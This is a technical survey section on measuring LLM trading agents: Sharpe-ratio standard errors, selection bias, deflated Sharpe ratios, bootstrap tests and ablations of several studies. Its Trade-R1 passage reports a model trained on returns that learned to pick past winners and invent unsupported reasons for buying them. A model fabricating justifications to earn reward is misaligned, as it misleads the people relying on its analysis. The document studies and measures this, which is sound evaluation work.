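Attributing returns by holdings can hide an agent's skill at moving into stocks before a rise and into cash before a fall. Suppose the market returns +4%, +4%, −4% and −4% over four months, and an agent holds only stocks for the first two months and only cash for the last two. It gains 8 percentage points through timing alone. The attribution assigns all 8 to the common return, because that is what the agent's stocks earned while it held them, and none to selection.

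A regression with a constant beta can make alpha too high or too low as a measure of stock picking. For this agent it gives a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of 2% a month, so the gain from timing looks like a gain from stock picking. If the market instead returns 6% in one month and 2% in the next, an agent that is fully invested for the first and half invested for the second earns 6% and 1%. The line through those two points has a slope of 1.25 and an intercept of −1.5%, so the agent gets a negative alpha even though it held more stock in the better month.

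*Jensen's alpha and the market-timing puzzle* suggests that this error is small for US mutual funds, whose measured performance barely changes when the method allows for timing. This may not hold for LLM agents, because they change their exposure much faster. Wang's agents, for example, sold most of their stocks within about five weeks in the 2020 crash.

A developer who has saved the daily holdings can measure timing directly:

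timing = sum over days of (share in stocks that day − average share) × market return that day.

The exposure part is the average share multiplied by the market's total return. In the four-month example, the average share is one half and the market's returns add up to zero, so exposure contributed nothing and timing contributed all 8 points. For the agent that earned 6% and 1%, exposure contributed 6 points and timing contributed 1.

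Wang used a similar split to find out why adding four risk rules to the prompt changed returns. The rules included keeping at least 30% in cash in uncertain markets and selling any stock that fell 8% below its purchase price. In a first study with three models, the rules added 9.0 points to the sum of daily returns, of which 4.6 came from the average share of the portfolio held in stocks, 3.7 from timing and 1.0 from the choice of stocks. In a second study, with GPT-5.6 Luna alone and two seeds per period, the same rules lowered the sum by 6.5 points, of which 2.2 came from timing.

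## Deciding whether a fall in performance is larger than chance

The same risk rules raised returns in one of Wang's studies and lowered them in the next. An agent's results can vary a lot through luck, because a test covers a limited number of days and the LLM does not respond the same way each time. Before looking for the cause of a fall in performance, a developer should check whether luck could easily have produced it.

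### The standard error of a Sharpe ratio

A standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value. If daily returns above the risk-free rate have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent days has a standard error of σ/√n. The daily Sharpe ratio is that average divided by σ, so when the true ratio is near zero, its standard error is about 1/√n. Annualizing multiplies both the ratio and its error by √252:

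standard error ≈ √(252 ÷ n).

*Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) makes the same connection by describing the Sharpe ratio as a rescaled t-statistic.

| Test | Trading days | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One KTD-FIN window | 43 | 2.42 | ±4.7 |
| Yang's validation period | 120 | 1.45 | ±2.8 |
| One year | 252 | 1.00 | ±2.0 |
| Full KTD-FIN test | 548 | 0.68 | ±1.3 |
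| Ten years | 2,520 | 0.32 | ±0.6 |

An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of zero has about a one in four chance of scoring above 1 over 120 days. TradingAgents reported a ratio of 5.60 over 61 days. The 95% interval for that result runs from about 1.5 to 9.7, and it does not account for the quarter having been favorable.

The formula assumes that days are independent and the distribution of returns stays the same. Lo (2002) derived standard errors for more general cases in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*. Autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's return and later ones, causes the largest errors. If it is 0.2 from one day to the next and fades geometrically, the standard error is √(1.2 ÷ 0.8) = 1.22 times as large. The annualized ratio is also 22% too high, because multiplying by √252 understates how much returns vary over a year. Lo found that autocorrelation in monthly returns could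 inflate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%.

Fat tails, meaning more extreme returns than a bell curve predicts, raise the standard error more when the true Sharpe ratio is very high than when it is near zero. At an annualized ratio of 6, returns with a kurtosis of 10 (a bell curve has 3) raise the standard error by about 11%. A few extreme days can still dominate the result of a short test.

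### Comparing two strategies or two periods

Two strategies that trade on the same days share much of their luck, and a comparison cancels the shared part. If their daily returns have a correlation of r and both true ratios are small, the standard error of the difference is

√(252 ÷ n) × √(2(1 − r)).

At r = 0.9 the second factor is 0.45, so the error over 120 days falls from 1.45 to 0.65. An error of 0.65 is still large compared with most plausible improvements.

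Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. To detect a difference of 0.3 at r = 0.9, the test therefore needs

years of data = 2.80² × 2(1 − 0.9) ÷ 0.3² ≈ 17.

The same calculation gives the years needed for other cases.

| True difference in Sharpe ratio | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
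|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

A developer can therefore test a small change to a prompt in a reasonable time if the two versions of the agent hold nearly the same portfolio, but not if they trade very differently.

Comparing one agent across two periods is harder because the periods share no days, so market movements don't cancel out. With 126 trading days in each period, each ratio has a standard error of 1.41 and the difference between them has a standard error of 2.0. The ratio would have to fall by 3.9 to be significant. *Profit Mirage* reported falls of 51% to 62% between two half-years, but a 60% fall from 3.0 to 1.2 would be well short of that threshold. All five of its agents declined, but this is weaker evidence than five independent declines because the agents traded in the same months and shared the same market luck.

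Subtracting a similar strategy's ratio from the agent's in each period also helps here. At r = 0.9, the standard error of the change in the agent's lead is 0.9, so a fall of about 1.8 is significant.

### Market history, training seeds and sampling

An agent's score depends on the market path, which is the sequence of prices and news in the test. It also depends on the random seeds used to train any smaller network and on sampling, the random choice of words each time the LLM responds.

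Sampling alone can change a large share of decisions. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), 450 pairs of runs started from the same prompt. The first responses matched in 44.9% of pairs, and all 24 daily decisions matched in 19.8%. The two runs in each pair filled orders under different rules, which could affect later decisions but not the first response.

Small differences can grow when earlier decisions affect later ones. *MANGO Arena* (2026) had LLM agents manage a simulated supply chain and reran the games with identical prompts, seeds and settings. In one round, a fire seemed to make the swings in one model's factory orders about six times as large. In the other, it made almost no difference, although failed calls had affected some of the games without a fire in that round. A developer who ran only one round of a stress test on a trading agent could draw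 either conclusion.

An LLM's responses can vary between runs even when the seed is fixed. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), the recorded seeds set the starting conditions and the order of actions but did not control the LLM's sampling. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) measures the effect of sampling by generating each strategy five times at a temperature of 0.7 and comparing the results with those at a temperature of 0. A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely words more often. A low temperature makes runs more repeatable, but a repeatable result may still be due to luck.

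Xu and colleagues point out that extra runs do not create independent market histories. A simple approximation shows how little they help. If scores have a standard deviation of s between runs, the average of k runs on one market path has a standard error of about

√(252 ÷ n + s² ÷ k).

In Yang's 120-day test, the spread between five seeds (s) was 0.62 for the network that used only prices and technical indicators. The standard error is 1.58 with one run, 1.48 with five and 1.45 with 100. With five runs over 240 days, it would be 1.06 if s stayed the same. The formula slightly overstates the total standard error because part of the spread between seeds also comes from chance movements in the market.

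In *EvolveTrade*, repeated runs make a short test look more precise than it is. The unmodified agent on GPT-5-mini had a Sharpe ratio of 1.55 ± 0.14 in January 2025, 5.88 ± 0.63 in September and −1.66 ± 0.25 in the month tested between them. These margins are standard deviations over three runs and don't include market luck, which gives a one-month Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 3.5 and the difference between two months a standard error of about 4.9. The gap of 7.5 between the best and worst months is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors. More runs on the same months would not reduce the error from market luck.

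### Picking the best of many variants

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, none of which has any skill, and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Over 120 days, the standard deviation is 1.45, so the winning prompt has an expected ratio of 1.87 × 1.45 = 2.7. Its expected ratio in the next period is zero, so the developer is likely to see a large fall even if the market hasn't changed.

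Yang ran a smaller search, choosing one of six prompts by their scores in January 2025. Each score was the average daily information coefficient divided by the standard deviation of the daily values. With only 20 trading days in the month, the score's standard error was at least about 0.22. The best of six independent, worthless prompts would be expected to score 0.28, but the winner scored only 0.104. Chance could therefore explain its negative score in February without any change in the market.

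LLM agents have many more settings to search. Nguyen and Pham list the number of agents, debate rounds, memory depth, temperature, prompt templates and evaluation windows. Three options for each make 729 combinations. If none had any skill and their returns were independent, the best combination would still be expected to show an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 4.6 over 120 trading days.

Variants of one agent are rarely independent, which lowers these figures. If the returns of the 20 prompts have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the expected best ratio drops from 2.7 to 2.7 × √(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) accounts for this by using the effective number of independent trials instead of the total number.

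A longer test also reduces the problem. The same paper gives an approximate minimum backtest length of 2 ln N ÷ S² years, where N is the number of trials and S is the highest annualized ratio the developer will accept from luck on average. For 20 trials and a limit of 1, this is six years. The approximation is cautious, since the figure of 1.87 above implies about 3.5 years.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

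Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for selection and for returns that do not follow a bell curve. If the best of the same 20 prompts has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 3.0 over 120 days, its daily ratio is 0.189.

1. Count every variant tried, including abandoned ones. Here N = 20.
2. Measure the standard deviation of the variants' daily Sharpe ratios. For independent variants without skill it is about 1/√120 = 0.091.
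3. Calculate the ratio that the best worthless variant would be expected to reach:

   bar = standard deviation × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718N))].

   Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of outcomes falls. The bracket comes to 1.90, close to the exact 1.87, so the bar is 0.174 a day, or about 2.75 annualized.
4. Compare the observed daily ratio, S, with the bar:

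   z = (S − bar) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1) × S² ÷ 4).

For returns that follow a bell curve, z is 0.17. On the bell curve, this corresponds to a probability of 57%, which is the deflated Sharpe ratio.

With a bar of zero, as if the developer had tried only one prompt, the result would be 98%.

The deflated figure of 57% is the chance that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equals the bar would score below the observed 3.0. *Backtesting and Validation*, a set of teaching notes, calls this figure a "selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill", but the probability that the agent has skill also depends on how common skilled agents are. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing these two probabilities among five common errors.

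Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, apply the correction to trials of language models that read masked news about S&P 500 companies and return probabilities of price moves. They logged 545 trials before evaluating their planned strategies. With that many trials over 139 days, the best Sharpe ratio expected by chance is about 0.26 a day, or 4.1 annualized. Their best strategy had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.50 after costs. Without the correction, the probability that its true Sharpe ratio was above zero would be about 87%. The correction raises the threshold from zero to the level expected by chance, which lowers the probability to 2.4%.

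The result depends on the spread of Sharpe ratios in step 2. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) picked the best of 901 policies for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola's. That policy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 42%, which implies a bar only slightly above 0.28. The bar could be that low only if the policies had very similar Sharpe ratios. A developer should report the number of trials and the spread of their Sharpe ratios along with the final probability.

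### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting measures how often the variant that wins on some of the data does poorly on the rest. It evaluates the selection procedure, whereas the deflated ratio evaluates the winning variant. The standard method for estimating this probability, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, has five steps.

1. Put the daily returns of all variants in one table, with a row for each date and a column for each variant.
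2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
3. Choose half of the blocks and find the variant with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank that variant against the others on the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat for every possible choice of half the blocks. The probability of overfitting is the share of cases in which the winner ranks in the lower half.

With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to choose the eight that form one half. A smaller example has two variants and four blocks, and uses total return instead of the Sharpe ratio. Variant A earns 8%, −1%, −1% and −1%, while variant B earns 1% in every block. A has the higher total, but it does better only on the half that contains the first block, and B does better on the other half. The winner on one half therefore loses on the other for all six possible choices, so the probability of overfitting is 100%. Variant A may have been lucky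 in the first block, or it may suit only the market conditions in that block.

If no variant has skill, the probability averages about 50%. *Backtesting and Validation* recommends rejecting a backtest when this probability is above 5%. But a low probability doesn't show that an LLM agent will cope with new conditions. If the model memorized the whole period, the same variant may win on both halves. All the blocks also come from one history, so the method can't test kinds of markets that didn't occur in it.

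### A paired block bootstrap as the default test

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed data. *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2008) develops a version that suits most comparisons between an agent and another strategy.

1. Pair the two strategies' returns by date.
2. Calculate the difference in their Sharpe ratios, D, and its standard error, s, with a method that allows for autocorrelation.
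3. Draw blocks of consecutive days at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original. Use the same days for both strategies, and treat the first day as following the last.
4. Calculate the difference D* and its standard error s* in the new series, and record |D* − D| ÷ s*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is (the number of recorded values at least as large as |D| ÷ s, plus 1) ÷ (the number of repetitions plus 1).

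Resampling the strategies' returns in pairs preserves the correlation between them, and resampling in blocks preserves the clustering of volatile days. Ledoit and Wolf simulated series of 120 observations for strategies with equal true Sharpe ratios, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time.

| Simulated returns | Older standard test | Block bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
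| Independent, bell curve | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Independent, fat tails | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| Clustered volatility | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Autocorrelated, fat tails | 14.5% | 5.1% |

The fat-tailed series had a Sharpe ratio of about 1 per period. A typical daily ratio is far lower, so fat tails alone should distort the older test less for a trading agent. But the choice of test still mattered for two real hedge funds with ten years of monthly returns, where the older test gave a p-value of 1.0% and the block bootstrap gave 29.4%.

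Blocks need to be long enough to keep related days together. Dehkordi and colleagues used blocks averaging five trading days. Ledoit and Wolf fit a model to the returns and simulate at least 1,000 series from it. They then choose the block length for which the share of 95% intervals containing the known difference is closest to 95%.

Their method assumes that the distribution of returns doesn't change during the sample. A test of market change can't assume this, so the developer should resample the old and new periods separately, then test the new D minus the old D, using a standard error of √(s_old² + s_new²). If the agent has several runs, each resample should draw runs at random and use the same dates for all of them. Treating five runs of 120 days as 600 independent days would make the result look far too certain.

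### Measures that reveal a change sooner

A change in performance takes longer to detect in average return than in most other measures. Suppose an agent's true average return falls from 0.05% a day to zero and its daily standard deviation is 1%. Detecting the fall with 80% power takes 2.80² × (1 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 3,100 trading days, or more than 12 years, even if the old average is known exactly.

A change in volatility can be detected much sooner, because a large move in either direction is informative. If the standard deviation rises from 1% to 1.5%, reaching the same statistical power takes about 24 days with normally distributed returns and 60 days with a kurtosis of 6. Volatility clustering lengthens both periods, but detection still takes months rather than years.

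Exposure and turnover come directly from the agent's holdings and orders, so the developer can see a change on the day it happens. Wang's agents sold most of their stocks within the 23 trading days of the 2020 crash, a period so short that a Sharpe ratio measured over it has a standard error of 3.3. A change in exposure shows that the agent's earlier returns may be a poor guide to its current risk, but not that the agent is doing worse, since selling before a fall may be right.

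The information coefficient can also make a change detectable sooner when the agent scores many stocks, because each day provides many comparisons. Dehkordi and colleagues used it to measure how well their models' readings ranked the day's stock moves. For d1-ultra, a commercial model they had selected using an earlier quarter, the coefficient fell from 0.097 in late 2025 to 0.039 in January to July 2026. This fall is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

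The coefficient for their own fine-tuned model fell from 0.065 to 0.020, a drop of about 2.1 standard errors. That would normally be significant, but they had chosen this model partly because of its high score in late 2025, so some decline was to be expected. On days with scheduled earnings reports, its coefficient rose from 0.106 to 0.134. This suggests that the decline came from other kinds of news, but they found the pattern after seeing the test results, so it needs a test on new data.

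## Finding which trained part fails when the market changes

A developer who has good evidence that an agent got worse in a new market still has to find the cause. The fault could be in the LLM, the prompt, the trading network or the reward used to train that network, and the portfolio's return doesn't show which. To find out, the developer can run an ablation, which means removing or replacing one part, leaving the rest unchanged and repeating the test.

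### Ablation by market regime

The effect of a part is the score with it minus the score without it. An average over the whole test can hide a failure. Suppose news scores add 4 percentage points to the return in a calm half-year and subtract 4 in a turbulent one. Over the full year they seem to do almost nothing. The developer should therefore calculate the effect separately in each regime, then take the difference:

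change in effect = effect in the new regime − effect in the old regime.

A large change in one part's effect during a crash suggests that this part is failing. A lower return doesn't show which part is failing, because most agents earn less in a crash.

Deleting an input from a trained network can be misleading about how much the input matters, because the network learned to expect it and may perform badly when it is missing. Retraining the network without the input is safer. *Alpha-R1* reports this test for an LLM that chooses trading signals. The LLM's annualized return on S&P 500 stocks in 2025 fell from 47.9% to 28.8% without summaries of market prices, and to 34.6% without news. These are full-year figures, so they don't show whether the news helped more in April's sell-off or in the recovery.

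A developer can also replace an input with a placebo, for example by shuffling the news scores among companies each day. This keeps the spread of the scores but removes their information about each company. If the shuffled scores hurt performance as much as the real ones, the network is reacting badly to extra noise, and a better LLM may not help.

In a simulator, the developer can change the market while keeping the agent the same. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) does this with a market maker, a trader that offers to buy and sell at slightly different prices and earns the difference. The policy, which doesn't use an LLM, learned from simulated orders split evenly between buys and sells, and it made steady profits on such orders. When the orders switched between phases of mostly buys and mostly sells, it had large drawdowns and repeatedly hit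 its inventory limit of eight units. Only the order flow had changed, so the losses came from the policy's fit to the old flow.

### A news-reading LLM and a separate trading network

In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang applied ablation to an LLM system in two real market periods. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with frozen weights, scores each company's news for sentiment, materiality, novelty and contradiction. It also produces two market-wide flags, one for overall sentiment and one for major economic events. A small trading network combines these scores and flags with prices, technical indicators and economic data, and divides the money among 20 large US stocks and an S&P 500 fund. The economic data are the VIX (an index of expected stock volatility), the 10-year Treasury yield and a credit spread, which is the extra interest that riskier companies pay.

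Yang trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the policy. Training took 500,000 steps on data from 2023 and 2024, and Yang repeated it with five seeds. The first test period, January to June 2025, includes the sell-off after the US tariff announcements, and the second, July to December 2025, was calmer.

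### The prompt-selection loop

Before training the network, Yang chose the scoring prompt from rewrites proposed by Anthropic's Claude. Claude received each rewrite's results on the January 2025 news before proposing the next. The five rewrites redefined materiality as surprise, added worked examples, split the reasoning into separate blocks, asked a what-if question, or combined three of these ideas.

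The version with worked examples performed best and passed all four of Yang's thresholds, but this was on the same January data used to select it, so the February data provided a fairer test.

| Measure | Threshold | Original, January | Chosen, January | Original, February | Chosen, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency-adjusted information coefficient | 0.05 | −0.024 | +0.104 | −0.212 | −0.044 |
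| Hit rate (share of directions predicted correctly) | 52% | 45.5% | 71.4% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Combined score | None | −0.144 | +0.191 | −0.210 | −0.230 |

In February the chosen prompt missed both thresholds, and its combined score was slightly worse than the original's. Yang still used the chosen prompt for the rest of the study. The hit rates probably come from very few predictions, since all six January values match fractions with small denominators, such as 5/7, 5/11 and 2/9.

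### Results in the tariff shock and afterward

Yang compared four versions of the agent. The table gives averages over the five seeds.

| Version | Inputs added to prices and technical indicators | Sharpe, early 2025 | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe, late 2025 | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | None | 0.010 | 34.9% | 0.809 | 15.0% |
| News | Four company scores, two market flags | −0.411 | 42.1% | 1.001 | 16.3% |
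| Economy | Three economic series, two market flags | −0.007 | 34.8% | 1.099 | 15.3% |
| News and economy | All of the above | −0.267 | 38.7% | 1.038 | 17.3% |

The news version's Sharpe ratio was 0.421 lower than the prices-only version's during the shock and 0.192 higher afterward. Yang concludes that company news adds noise when economy-wide risk dominates, and that the economic inputs act as a brake.

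The design doesn't fully separate the two groups, because the LLM's market flags are in both the news version and the economy version. Comparing the combined version with each of these avoids the problem, because the combined version differs from the economy version only by the four company scores, and from the news version only by the three economic series.

| Inputs added | Effect on Sharpe, early 2025 | Effect on Sharpe, late 2025 |
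|---|---|---|
| Four company scores | −0.260 | −0.061 |
| Three economic series | +0.144 | +0.037 |

By this measure, the company scores hurt results in both periods, though only slightly in the second. The news version's lead over the prices-only version in late 2025 may therefore come partly from the market flags.

The prices-only version also did badly in the shock, with a drawdown of 35%, while the S&P 500 fell about 19% from its February peak to its April low. This version has no LLM inputs, so the news scores can't have caused most of the damage. The economy version's drawdown was almost the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a brake. With a brake, the share of money in stocks should fall when the VIX rises, and Yang could check this from the daily holdings.

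### How a signal can stay useful while the policy fails

A network can lose money with a signal that still predicts returns. The information coefficient measures only whether the signal ranks stocks correctly, while the network also decides how much to hold. The right amount depends on volatility. A common way to weigh return against risk is

benefit = position × edge − (risk aversion ÷ 2) × position² × variance.

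Suppose the signal's edge is 0.05% a day, the daily standard deviation is 1% and risk aversion is 5. The best position is edge ÷ (risk aversion × variance) = 0.0005 ÷ (5 × 0.0001) = 1, or fully invested, and the benefit is 0.025% a day. If the standard deviation doubles to 2% while the edge stays the same, the best position drops to a quarter of the portfolio. A network that stays fully invested then has a benefit of −0.05% a day, even though the signal is as accurate as before.

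Inputs can also move outside the range the network was trained on. The VIX averaged 16.1 in Yang's training period and never exceeded 38.6, but it closed at 52.3 on April 8, 2025. Scaled with the training period's mean and standard deviation, that close is 11 standard deviations above average, which exceeds the pipeline's input cap of 10.

Alternatively, the signal itself may have stopped working. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) describes this as the main difficulty for a single trading policy, which can keep relying on relationships that no longer hold.

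Telling these explanations apart requires the information coefficient for the test period. Yang gives values for 2023–2024, January 2025 and February 2025, and the February value is negative. This evidence doesn't show that valid signals failed in the shock, because the signals may no longer have been valid. A developer could test this directly by calculating the coefficient for each month of early 2025 from the saved scores, then giving the same scores to a fixed rule that holds the five highest-scoring stocks. If the coefficient stays positive and the rule beats an equal-weight portfolio of all the stocks, but the network doesn't, the network is the weak part.

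### Checking the paper's other claims

None of the differences between versions is statistically significant. In early 2025, every comparison with the prices-only version had a p-value above 0.1, and in late 2025 the combined version's lead had a p-value of 0.49. The claim that the effect of news depends on the regime relies on the change in that effect, which is 0.192 − (−0.421) = 0.613. If the results are independent across versions and periods, variation between seeds alone gives this change a standard error of about 0.58. Market luck, which the seeds don't capture, adds more uncertainty.

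The tables in Yang's paper don't support the abstract's claim of an information coefficient "above 0.15 on held-out data", which is repeated in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference. The only values above 0.15 are 0.177 for materiality and 0.233 for contradiction, which are average coefficients divided by their standard deviations. The averages themselves are 0.029 and 0.040, and they come from 117 days in 2023 and 2024, the network's training period. Sentiment, the score that most directly predicts direction, had a t-statistic of only 1.00.

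Yang also tested whether trading costs explain the result in the shock, using only seed 42. At the standard cost of 0.10%, the prices-only version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.156 and the combined version 0.674. Seed 42 is also one of the five seeds in the main test, but the combined version's five Sharpe ratios there have a mean of −0.267 and a standard deviation of 0.284, so none of them can be above about 0.30. The cost check must therefore come from a different run or setup, and it provides little evidence about the effect of costs in the main results.

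Yang states that the agent gives 58% of its decision weight to economic inputs. This figure comes from a separate set of decision trees that predicts five-day returns, so it doesn't measure what the trading network does. Trees can also rely heavily on economic series merely because these have the same value for every stock on a given day, which helps the trees identify the date and memorize how the whole market moved. To measure the network's own reliance, a developer could shuffle the economic inputs across days and see how much its trades change.

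The LLM was released on July 21, 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*), after the network's training period, the prompt selection and the whole tariff shock, so nobody could have run this system in the first test period. The LLM's training data may also include what happened to these companies. Memorized outcomes would normally help the news version in early 2025, when it did worst, so they don't explain that result. But they could have hurt it indirectly by making the scores more accurate in 2023 and 2024, so that the network learned to give the scores too much weight on later dates.

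### Replacing the inputs and the reward

A trading network can also fail because its reward trained the wrong behavior. *GIFT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the PPO network, its settings and the test dates the same, and replaced only the inputs and the reward. Before each test, an LLM writes code that computes features such as momentum and downside risk. It also adds terms to the reward, which can include penalties for drawdowns, frequent trading and concentrated holdings. The LLM is not used during the test.

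The study covers six half-years from late 2020 to 2023. In each, the network adapts during the first half and is scored on the second. For one mixed portfolio of five stocks, the new design returned 12.2% in late 2021, about the same as the standard one. In early 2022, when the market fell, it lost 13.6%, while the standard design lost 32.7%. On technology stocks, the gap in early 2022 was much smaller, with losses of 22.0% and 25.4%.

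A further ablation on technology stocks tests the two changes separately. Removing the new features increased the average maximum drawdown by 1.3 percentage points, while removing the new reward terms increased it by 3.1 points. The reward terms therefore seem to matter more for drawdowns, but these averages cover all six periods and don't show whether the terms mattered most when the market fell.

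In a comparison of simpler designs, adding a fixed risk-based reward to the standard network improved all five performance measures in early 2022 but none in early 2023, when a few technology companies led the market up. The five measures are all calculated from the same returns, so they count as roughly one result per period. The LLM that designed the features and rewards may also have been trained on data showing how these years turned out.

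### How Trading-R1 builds its reward

When developers train the LLM's own weights on market outcomes, the signal and the policy are harder to test separately, because the same weights are used to read the news and choose the trade. In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first to organize an investment report, then to support its claims with quotations, and finally to make a decision. Each stage combines fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning.

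1. Smooth the stock's price and calculate its return over the next 3, 7 and 15 days.
2. Divide each return by its recent volatility and combine the three with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.
3. Rank the stock's dates by the result. The top 15% become "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", the next 38% "hold", the next 12% "sell" and the last 3% "strong sell".
4. Compare the model's answer with the label. A correct answer earns 1, the right direction with the wrong strength earns 0.75, and other answers lose between 0.75 and 2.25.

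With these shares, 47% of the labels favor buying and 15% favor selling. A model that always answers "buy" averages −0.06, while one that always answers "sell" averages −0.92, so the model loses least by leaning toward "buy" when the news is ambiguous. If the market changed and the shares reversed, with 47% of labels favoring selling, always answering "buy" would average −0.81, and training would have rewarded a habit that fits only a rising market.

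Xiao and colleagues chose the uneven shares to reflect the long-term rise of large US stocks. They acknowledge that training mostly on large companies during the rise of 2024 and 2025 gave the model a structural bias toward buying.

The paper's description of the reward contains two inconsistencies that affect what the model learned. According to the text, false "buy" signals receive heavier penalties, but the printed reward table gives −2.00 for a "strong buy" before a large fall and −2.25 for a "strong sell" before a large rise. Swapping the table's rows and columns would match the text. Always buying would then earn an average reward of −0.19 and always selling −0.86, so the reward would still favor buying. The printed algorithm also calculates returns over the previous 3, 7 and 15 days instead of the next 3, 7 and 15. If the actual code does the same, the reward trained the model to recognize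 stocks that had already risen.

The test is hard to interpret because it runs from June to August 2024, in the middle of a dataset that covers January 2024 to May 2025. Xiao and colleagues excluded those three months from training, but later training examples can still reveal what happened in them. A September example may include company accounts for the summer and a 200-day average that includes summer prices. The model's pretraining may also cover the test months, since Alibaba released the Qwen3 family in April 2025, according to Willison.

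Trading-R1, which combines fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, earned between 2.4% and 8.1% on the six assets tested, an average of 5.0%. A version with fine-tuning alone averaged 1.8%, and one with reinforcement learning alone averaged 1.5%. This ablation suggests the two kinds of training work better together, but it covers a single quarter in which the S&P 500 rose about 7%, so it can't show whether either kind would do harm in a falling market.

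### Rewards that teach the model to pick past winners

Subtracting the index's return from the reward keeps a model from being rewarded merely because the market rose, but the model can still learn which stocks happened to do well. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese stocks from July 2024 to June 2025 and rewarded it for beating the index over the next 10 days. They tested it in China and the US from July to October 2025, a period after the base model's release.

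| Version | Return in China | Return in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.60% | 16.90% |
| Trained on market returns only | 37.62% | 12.63% |
| Trained on returns and quality of reasoning | 37.76% | 15.34% |

Training on returns helped in the market that supplied the training data and hurt in the other one. The model's reasoning also got worse. In China, the share of unsupported statements rose from 2% to 23%, and its consistency score, which compares evidence, reasoning and decision, fell from 0.90 to 0.44. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model memorized stocks that had done well and invented reasons for buying them. Counting how often it bought the training period's best-performing stocks would test this more directly.

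Their remedy adjusts the reward by a consistency score, s, from another LLM:

- if the excess return r is positive, the reward is r × (0.5 + s);
- otherwise, it is r × (2 − s).

When s is 0.9, a 2% gain counts as 2.8 and a 2% loss as −2.2, compared with 1.4 and −3.6 when s is 0.2. Gains therefore count for more, and losses for less, when a decision is well supported. This weighting recovered much of the lost US return, but the return was still lower than the untrained model's. Both markets rose during the test, so it shows how training transfers between countries but not how it holds up in a crash.

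Alpha-R1 also subtracts the benchmark's return from its reward. Its developers trained it on 2024 data and tested it on 2025 data, a cleaner split than Trading-R1's. They report betas of only 0.12 to 0.24 as evidence that market exposure didn't produce the profits. Such low betas are surprising for a portfolio of ten stocks with no short positions, which would normally have a beta near 1. A developer should check that the portfolio and index returns cover the same hours before relying on these figures.

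Xia and colleagues warn that a policy trained with reinforcement learning can also exploit flaws in a backtest or its cost model and then fail badly on new data.

### Fine-tuning results in three kinds of market

Pan and Liew (2026), in *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, report unusually clear results for each market regime. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions instead of market returns. A thousand questions came from trading textbooks and 400 from S&P 500 data for 2010 to 2025. Three other LLMs checked the answers. The full method adds worked reasoning to each answer, then adds copies of the questions with reordered options and different indicator settings.

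The trading test has 150 episodes of 25 days, 50 each in rising, falling and mixed markets. Each day the model chooses one of nine positions, from a large bet on a fall to a large bet on a rise. It can borrow, and trading is free. Exposure in the table is the average position size relative to the money in the account.

| Model | Rising | Falling | Mixed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning | +24.61% | −4.93% | −0.99% | 1.11 |
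| Fine-tuned on plain, unchecked questions | +27.57% | −14.25% | +0.19% | 1.22 |
| Checked answers and worked reasoning | +22.39% | −13.39% | +0.22% | 0.96 |
| Full method | +43.66% | −21.67% | +0.93% | 1.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +21.26% | +14.59% | +0.26% | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +45.84% | −14.45% | +0.29% | 1.30 |

Averaged over all episodes, the full method raised the return from 6.23% to 7.64%. That average weights each kind of market equally. If 20% of episodes had rising markets, 40% falling and 40% mixed, the fine-tuned model's return would be about 2 percentage points lower than the original's.

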